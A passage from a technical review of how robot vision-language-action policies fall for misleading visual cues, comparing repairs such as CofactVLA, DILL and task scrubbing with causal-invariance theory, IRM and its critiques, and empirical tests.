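Altering recorded images can also help when collecting new data isn't possible. Xing and colleagues cut objects out of the images and swapped them between scenes. On a real robot, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also lowered the score in SIMPLER, where every run without the altered images had followed the shortcut. Xing and colleagues didn't evaluate task success in SIMPLER.

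### High scores in unchanged scenes

LIBERO, a standard benchmark, can miss these failures. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that its test tasks differ from its training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start, so a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the policy grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed the gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. With objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on one set of tasks, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

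In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time. Their benchmark covers seven kinds of change and, according to *See What Matters* (2026), contains 10,030 tasks. The table shows success rates for four of the seven kinds.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
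| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% |

As in Grant and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on some tasks without an instruction as with one, so its tolerance of reworded instructions isn't evidence that it understands them. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the models they tested tended to fetch the original object.

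But a low score on these benchmarks doesn't always mean that a policy relied on a misleading cue. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to movements of the arm, which can make a policy fail even when it attends to the right object. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a moved camera was 16.8%, compared with 59.7% when it had a second camera on the wrist. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements in a local frame of reference derived from what it observes. Its success rates average 82% across the seven kinds of change, without using causal inference.

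### CofactVLA: comparing actions with and without the instruction

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) modifies π0.5 by comparing its outputs for the same scene with and without an instruction. π0.5 generates movements by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and repeatedly shifts them in a direction the network predicts, called the velocity. CofactVLA computes one velocity with the instruction, v, and one with the instruction masked, v₀. It then makes two corrections.

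1. **Actions.** Split v into a part parallel to v₀ and a part v⊥ at right angles to it. Follow v + 2v⊥ instead of v.
2. **Features.** In two late layers of the vision-language part, find the directions in which the features vary more without the instruction than with it. Remove 15% of the features' component in those directions.

Suppose v = (3, 4) and v₀ = (1, 0). The parallel part of v is (3, 0) and v⊥ is (0, 4), so the corrected velocity is (3, 12). This step triples the perpendicular part and leaves the parallel part unchanged, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as eradicating visual bias. If the policy ignores the instruction completely, v equals v₀ and the correction is zero. The first correction can therefore strengthen an influence that the instruction already has, but can't create one.

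Of the three repairs discussed here, only CofactVLA includes a causal graph. In the graph, the instruction and a "visual confounder" both affect the action, and the image affects the "visual confounder". Because this variable lies on the path from image to action, it isn't a confounder in the usual sense. The graph describes a shortcut inside the policy rather than how the demonstrations were produced.

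Zhang and colleagues also prove that the second correction isolates the confounder exactly. The proof assumes that the features split into two separate parts, one for the confounder and one for everything useful, and that the confounder's part grows more than the other when the instruction is missing. (The published inequality compares the confounder's part with itself, presumably by mistake.) These assumptions already include most of the conclusion, and the paper doesn't test them.

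Masking the instruction is a real intervention on the network, but the masked output may not be only bias, because a policy needs to know where the objects and obstacles are even without an instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that an instruction can help the network find the right object in the image, but can also directly trigger a memorised movement. Masking the whole instruction removes both influences, so a method that amplifies the difference between the masked and unmasked outputs may amplify the memorised movement too.

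CofactVLA nevertheless achieved strong results on a real robot arm. Zhang and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks and ran 100 trials per task. In familiar scenes, CofactVLA succeeded 90.8% of the time and π0.5 71.0%. With new tablecloths, distracting objects or reworded instructions, CofactVLA succeeded 75.8% of the time and π0.5 23.5%. In one task, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers changed the plates and covered the table with a checked cloth.

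This gap is too large to be chance, but the paper doesn't show which correction produced it. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately only on standard LIBERO, where the baseline scored 97.0% and the full method 98.5%. They also didn't try adding demonstrations on a few different tablecloths. On LIBERO-Plus, CofactVLA averaged 69.1% over all seven kinds of change, compared with 67.9% for the next-best system in their table. The table leaves out π0.5, so the gain over the unmodified model is unknown.

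### DILL: predicting features that don't depend on the view

Kim and colleagues call their method DILL, for domain-invariant latent lookahead. "Domain" refers to visual conditions such as viewpoint, lighting and background. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take short clips from about 158,000 simulated and real recordings, and make altered versions with different viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting, camera characteristics or image quality.
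2. Train a task encoder to give two altered versions of the same clip similar features. Train a domain encoder to give different clips with the same alteration similar features. An extra loss term discourages correlation between the two sets of features.
3. Train the policy to predict the task features of the next stretch of video from the current image and the instruction. Also train it to form a description of the present that is uncorrelated with the domain features. It chooses its actions from the prediction and this description.

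The policy needs neither encoder when it controls the robot. Kim and colleagues tested it on LIBERO tasks with swapped views, as Xing and colleagues had. In the next table, every version except the first also learned from the altered recordings. The last column shows how often the robot did a task associated with the view instead of the task in the instruction.

| Training | Success, usual views | Success, swapped views | Followed the view |
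|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Imitation with altered recordings | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The shortcut almost disappeared even without future prediction, so prediction isn't what removed it. Results on a real arm were consistent with this. With camera views swapped, the robot followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials with DILL, 83.3% with a version that used current task features instead of future ones, and 29.7% with imitation only. Prediction seems to help with ordinary performance and perhaps with other visual changes, where full DILL did about five percentage points better than the version using current features.

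DILL's headline score on LIBERO-Plus is also 69.1%, but it isn't comparable with CofactVLA's because it averages only the four visual kinds of change. CofactVLA averages 73.0% on those four, though DILL used only one external camera, which makes the test harder. A policy that learned from the same altered recordings by imitation alone reached 38.2%, which is good evidence that DILL's two encoders improve performance beyond what the altered data achieves alone.

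DILL's average success rate falls to 50.8% across all seven kinds of change. With reworded instructions, its success rate is only 2.9%, the lowest in the comparison. Kim and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation across instructions. The policy may have stopped relying on the view but come to rely on the exact wording.

Kim and colleagues don't state a causal graph or identification assumptions. They call the term that separates task from domain an "approximate disentanglement regularizer". "Approximate" is accurate because the term penalises correlation, and two uncorrelated sets of features can still depend on each other. Linear classifiers identified the visual conditions from DILL's final features with 25.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for ordinary imitation and 21.7% for chance, so DILL's features contained much less linearly readable information about those conditions.

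### Scrubbing the task from the image

Gerigk and colleagues use a simpler method, task scrubbing. Like Wen and colleagues' method for removing the previous action, it uses an adversary, but this one is trained to identify the task from the averaged image features before they are combined with the instruction. Reversing the sign of the adversary's training signal trains the image part of the network to make the task harder to identify, while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. Because the image features keep changing, the instruction becomes the more reliable cue to the task.

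Gerigk and colleagues tested it on pairs of tasks, with a different visual cue for each task. The table shows average results over three training runs, before and after scrubbing, for two LIBERO tasks filmed from widely separated viewpoints.

| Model | Success, swapped views | Followed the view | Success, usual views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
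| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing removed the shortcut in only two of the three runs and made the policy worse from the usual viewpoints. On a real two-armed robot, the researchers made a cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicate which side the cup belonged on. When they broke that link, SmolVLA's success rate was 47.5% without scrubbing and 92.5% with it. For a version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model, scrubbing raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Each of these success rates comes from one training run.

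Datasets may not fully explain why models follow misleading cues. In a second simulator, where the background predicted the task, the older version of SmolVLA always followed the background and the standard version never did, although both learned from the same demonstrations. The standard version still succeeded in only 5% of those trials, so avoiding the shortcut is not enough to complete the task.

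Scrubbing doesn't delete the cue, since a linear classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training. Gerigk and colleagues present the method as adversarial training, a form of regularisation. They define the instruction, the relevant visual information and the irrelevant cue as separate variables, but they don't draw a causal graph or claim that the method identifies a causal effect.

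The method penalises all visual information that predicts the task, whether or not it is misleading. This does little harm when there are only two tasks and they differ only in a known cue. But nobody has tested the method in a setting such as a kitchen with hundreds of tasks, where the objects in view are useful evidence of which tasks are possible. The penalty's strength also has to be tuned for each model, and the chosen values ranged from 0.175 to 12. The researchers chose them partly by success on the swapped combinations, so the test results are somewhat optimistic.

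### Supplying what the data lack

If each instruction always comes with the same view, a robot can't learn from more such recordings which of the two to follow. Each repair therefore relies on information from outside the demonstrations. CofactVLA assumes that the instruction should determine the action. Kim and colleagues list visual changes that shouldn't affect the action, and Gerigk and colleagues supply task labels and the judgement that the image shouldn't reveal the task. These causal assumptions were true in the experiments because the researchers had set up the cues, but they can be false elsewhere. For example, Kim and colleagues note that a background pattern may be irrelevant in one setting and part of the task in another.

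Demonstrations that combine the factors in new ways provide the same information in the form of data. Xing and colleagues' third object eliminated the shortcut on a real robot without a new training method. Nobody had to know beforehand that the camera was the misleading cue, but the same task had to be filmed from both sides. The variety must be added to the data that contain the coincidence. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the altered recordings came from other tasks, while the LIBERO demonstrations still linked each task to its view, and the policy trained by imitation kept the shortcut.

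No study has compared any of the three repairs with putting the same effort into such connecting demonstrations. Gerigk and colleagues' tuning procedure already requires someone to set up the swapped combinations for testing, and at that point it may be as easy to record a few demonstrations of them. Nobody can reassemble the rooms and robots behind an archive such as Open X-Embodiment, so altered images and changes to training are the practical options there.

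Developers of the leading VLAs have mostly changed the data they collect. According to Xing and colleagues, the data for π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics vary some factors while holding others fixed, and mostly exclude the Open X-Embodiment dataset. Kadam and Parsa report that recordings from other robots and environments were important to π0.5's performance in unfamiliar homes, but that adding web images and text had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

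## Whether causal knowledge makes policies generalise

Collecting more varied data can help prepare a robot for unfamiliar places. Causal methods instead rely on some relationships being the same everywhere. A box's weight depends on its size and contents in any warehouse, but the correlation between its weight and the colour of its shelf depends on how that warehouse arranges its stock. A predictor that uses only the causes of weight should therefore keep working after someone rearranges the shelves. da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that a policy that uses only causal predictors is "inherently robust to distribution shifts". Schölkopf and colleagues add that a robot with a causal model should need fewer examples to adapt, because it can reuse the parts that haven't changed.

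Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the exact guarantee and its conditions. The inputs must include every direct cause of the target, the mechanism that produces the target must stay the same, and the new setting must differ from the old one only through interventions on the inputs. The causal predictor then has the smallest possible worst-case error:

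θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ loss(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

Here Q ranges over all the distributions that such interventions can produce, however extreme. The formula concerns only the worst of them, so another predictor may do better in most of the environments where a robot works.

### A force sensor that can mislead

In an invented example, a robot estimates the weight y of a box. It knows the box's size x but not its contents e. It also has a reading s from a force sensor in its gripper, which includes sensor noise u. All quantities are deviations from their averages:

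y = x + e

s = y + u

The variables x, e and u are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. Size is a cause of weight, and the sensor reading is an effect of weight. If the robot uses size alone, its error is e, which has a mean square of 1.

The best linear estimate from both inputs is x + 0.8(s − x), because s − x equals e + u and e accounts for 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the variance of that sum. The error is 0.2e − 0.8u, with a mean square of 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. The table shows how both estimates perform when conditions change and the robot doesn't adjust.

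| Conditions | Squared error, size alone | Squared error, size and sensor |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variance of the sensor noise rises to 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Sensor is upside down, so s = −y + u | 1 | 5.96 |
| Contents are heavier by 2 on average | 5 | 0.36 |

Using only the cause, size, protects the robot when the sensor is upside down but makes it less accurate under the milder change. The variance of the sensor noise would have to reach 1.5, six times its training value, before size alone did as well as size and the sensor together. In a fleet where all the other robots worked under training conditions, about 14% of the robots would need to have upside-down sensors before size alone gave the lower average error.

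In the last row, an unrecorded cause of weight has changed, so the conditions of the guarantee no longer hold. Unlike size, the sensor responds to that cause, so the estimate that includes the sensor reading, an effect of weight, is much better.

A robot that knew its sensor was upside down, and knew how the reading depends on weight, could also reverse the sign of the reading and get its error back to 0.2. Knowing the causal structure can therefore make a non-causal input usable again, which makes it different from using only causes as inputs.

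### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have causal knowledge. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much lower the expected reward of the agent's policy is than that of the best policy. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions on its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. For small regret, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and with zero regret the model is exact.

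The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a robot earns a reward for guessing correctly whether a hidden box is heavy or light. An observer tells it that, with probability q, someone has made the box heavy. If the robot switches its guess from light to heavy at q = 0.375, the observer can infer that 20% of the original boxes were heavy, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Interventions on other variables reveal which variables affect which. A robot with the right causal model would change its estimate of the weight if it learned that someone had enlarged the box, but not if it learned that someone had tampered with the sensor.

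The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it can't observe.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision must not change the parts of the environment that determine its reward.

The result also has rare exceptions, in which the probabilities happen to hide a causal link. However, it allows the agent to be told which intervention has taken place. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much as one that is told.

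The third condition excludes most of robotics. Guessing a box's weight satisfies it, but pushing the box doesn't, because the push changes where the box is and so what the robot can achieve next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem: if an agent can pursue many different goals, an observer can recover the probability of each next state after each action. It also shows that an agent concerned only with immediate results needs no such model, even if it acts optimally. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems on robust decisions under uncertainty.

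Neither of the first two papers shows that a robot needs an explicit causal graph. Richens and Everitt's result is about the information in a policy, which could be spread across millions of network weights. The result also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent, and they note that training can't do so if the data can't determine the causal model. An agent that has to cope with only a few kinds of change may need only part of the model. For instance, a warehouse robot whose sensor sometimes gets noisier doesn't need a model of why boxes differ in weight.

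### Finding what stays the same

When the causal graph is unknown, a learning algorithm can search for relationships that hold across several environments. Martin Arjovsky, David Lopez-Paz and two colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in 2019. IRM keeps the data from each environment separate and looks for features for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment, whereas ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average error.

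Suppose the robot has data from two warehouses, with sensor noise variances of 0.25 and 1. The best weight on s − x is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so no single rule that uses both inputs is best in both warehouses. For a rule that uses size alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both. IRM would therefore keep size and drop the sensor.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss L of each environment:

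L(φ) + λ · |∂L(w·φ)/∂w|² at w = 1

Here φ is the prediction and w rescales it. The penalty is zero if a slight rescaling wouldn't reduce the error in that environment.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this substitute can do worse than ordinary training. In its example, the target and two cues each take the value 1 or −1. The first cue matches the target 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training has a test loss of 0.28. Exact IRM, which uses only the first cue, reduces this to 0.18, whereas the simplified version that the penalty approximates raises it to 0.38. These figures assume unlimited data, so more recordings wouldn't help.

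Even exact IRM may need more training environments than are available. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a linear model in which some features relate differently to the target in each environment. IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than these unstable features, so 20 unstable features would require at least 21 environments. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses the unstable features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the right one.

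In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves correctly on almost all the training data but relies on unstable features once the environment is different enough. IRM's penalty for this predictor is very small. This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would produce it.

A predictor can also be stable across environments without being a cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses methods that require a predictor to have the same error in every environment, using a system with the same causal structure as the sensor example. If only the sensor noise varies between warehouses, these methods select size. If only the variability of the contents differs, they select the sensor, because its prediction error stays at 0.25 while the error from using size changes. If both vary, no predictor meets the requirement.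 We can only tell whether the selected predictor is a cause if we know which parts of the system changed.

Finding stable features may also be computationally hard. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which exhaustive search can identify the stable features from a modest amount of data. They show that no efficient algorithm can find those features if a related problem is as hard as they assume. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was limited evidence that IRM outperformed ordinary training.

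### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the invariance argument on 16 tasks with data about people, such as predicting income, diabetes or hospital readmission. Each dataset covers several groups or places, so a model can be trained on some and tested on others. They used published research and expert advice to select the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also chose a broader set of "arguably causal" features. In the diabetes task, the strict set included education and past smoking. Obesity was only in the broader set, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

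Models that used every available feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new settings. Their accuracy also fell no more in new settings than that of the causal models, except in one task where the causal model always predicted the most common outcome. The researchers could run IRM and four other causal methods on eight of the tasks, and none outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

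This result is partly due to how little information the strict selections contained. For hospital mortality, the strict selection had 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on it did little more than predict the most common outcome. The broader selection, with 1,445 features for hospital mortality, is a fairer test, but it didn't transfer better than the full set either.

Like the force sensor, effects of the outcome were often useful. In all five tasks with features that the researchers classified as effects, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings. Used alone, the effects did very badly in new settings in two of the five tasks.

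Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in this kind of data. The replies differ on which assumption fails.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. For many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in the income task, the relationship with the outcome changed a lot between settings, while for many non-causal features it was stable. The researchers attribute this to misclassified features or unmeasured confounders. They also simulated data in which the causal model performed best once the influence of the other features changed sign. However, their equation computes the outcome directly from those other features, which would make them causes too. The simulation therefore shows that stable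 features predict better than unstable ones, whether or not the stable ones are causes.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between settings. A non-causal feature can then help because it carries information about the confounder, much as the force sensor reveals a change in the boxes' contents. In one of their comparisons, a standard tree-based model was 69.9% accurate in new settings with the strictly causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. IRM was 64.9% accurate with all features.

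Other researchers argue that the tests are too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found that in most of the leading benchmarks they examined, models that are more accurate in familiar settings are also more accurate in new ones. They take this as a sign that the misleading cues don't change in a way that would hurt a model relying on them, so the benchmarks can't be used to test for that reliance.

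Average scores can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models tended to do worse the better they did in familiar settings. They report that these groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

Both camps' results fit the sensor example, where the causal estimate does better only under a severe change. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found the same pattern in medical data with artificial cues. Methods designed to generalise to new settings significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the misleading cue was extremely strong in training and reversed in the test. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the cue.

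### Evidence from robots

Experiments on robots have mostly used severe changes. Swapping the camera views that a VLA associates with two tasks is like turning the force sensor upside down, because the cue now indicates the wrong answer. The repairs succeed in such tests, which is good evidence that a policy can stop following a harmful cue. The tests don't measure how often cues reverse in ordinary use, or how much accuracy a policy loses by ignoring cues that haven't reversed.

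Researchers also tend to supply the causal knowledge in advance when they test in simulation. da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart with misleading features present. The controller closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap that those features caused, but it was designed to ignore them.

CausalWorld, a benchmark that Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues introduced in 2020, made it easier to study how policies handle controlled changes. A simulated three-fingered robot builds shapes from blocks. Experimenters can change variables such as the blocks' mass, size or colour separately, and test the policy on values inside or outside its training range. The first results came from standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with no causal model, which performed best on the kinds of variation included in their training. These results support varied training and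 provide a baseline for causal methods, but they do not show that causal methods do better.

More direct support comes from predicting how people move, which a robot needs to do in a crowd. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2025), Rahimi, Luan and colleagues replayed simulated scenes with one person removed to find out which pedestrians influence one another. They trained a network to reflect these influences in its internal representation while it also learned from real recordings, where the influences were not labelled. This improved predictions in unfamiliar simulated conditions and on real pedestrian data.

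Rahimi and colleagues also found that existing models were already fairly robust to the removal of irrelevant people. The models had more difficulty with indirect effects, where one person influences another through a third, so causal labels did more than help them ignore distractions. But the network only forecast movements, so the study doesn't show whether a robot that acted on the forecasts would navigate better. CREST and the crowd-navigation framework controlled real robots, but in few trials, and their comparisons didn't isolate the value of causal adjustment.

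Large policies can do useful factory work without an explicit causal graph. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

The 96% success rate is much weaker evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions. A production line is a new setting after the laboratory, but a controlled one, with known parts and a repeated task. Success on one such task doesn't show what would happen if the lighting, the containers or the position of the parts changed, or if a previously reliable cue began to indicate the wrong part. A policy could reach 96% by using stable non-causal cues, just as the robot with the force sensor does best by using the sensor while it works.

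Lopez-Paz argues that a deployed system always meets some conditions that its data didn't cover, because the world keeps producing new environments. This is a reply to the strongest case for relying on scale, which is that enough data would include every correlation in every environment, so a model would not need a separate principle of invariance. For robots, much depends on which conditions the data do cover, as the experiment with the two bags showed.

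A policy that succeeds without an explicit causal graph may still have learned causal knowledge. If Richens and Everitt's result extends to robots that change their surroundings, a policy that stayed reliable under enough different changes would have to contain the equivalent of a causal model, even if its designers hadn't intended it. It is still unclear whether building in causal structure gives a robot any benefit that training on varied data doesn't. Testing this would require training the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without the causal component, then comparing the two resulting policies under both mild changes and reversed cues.
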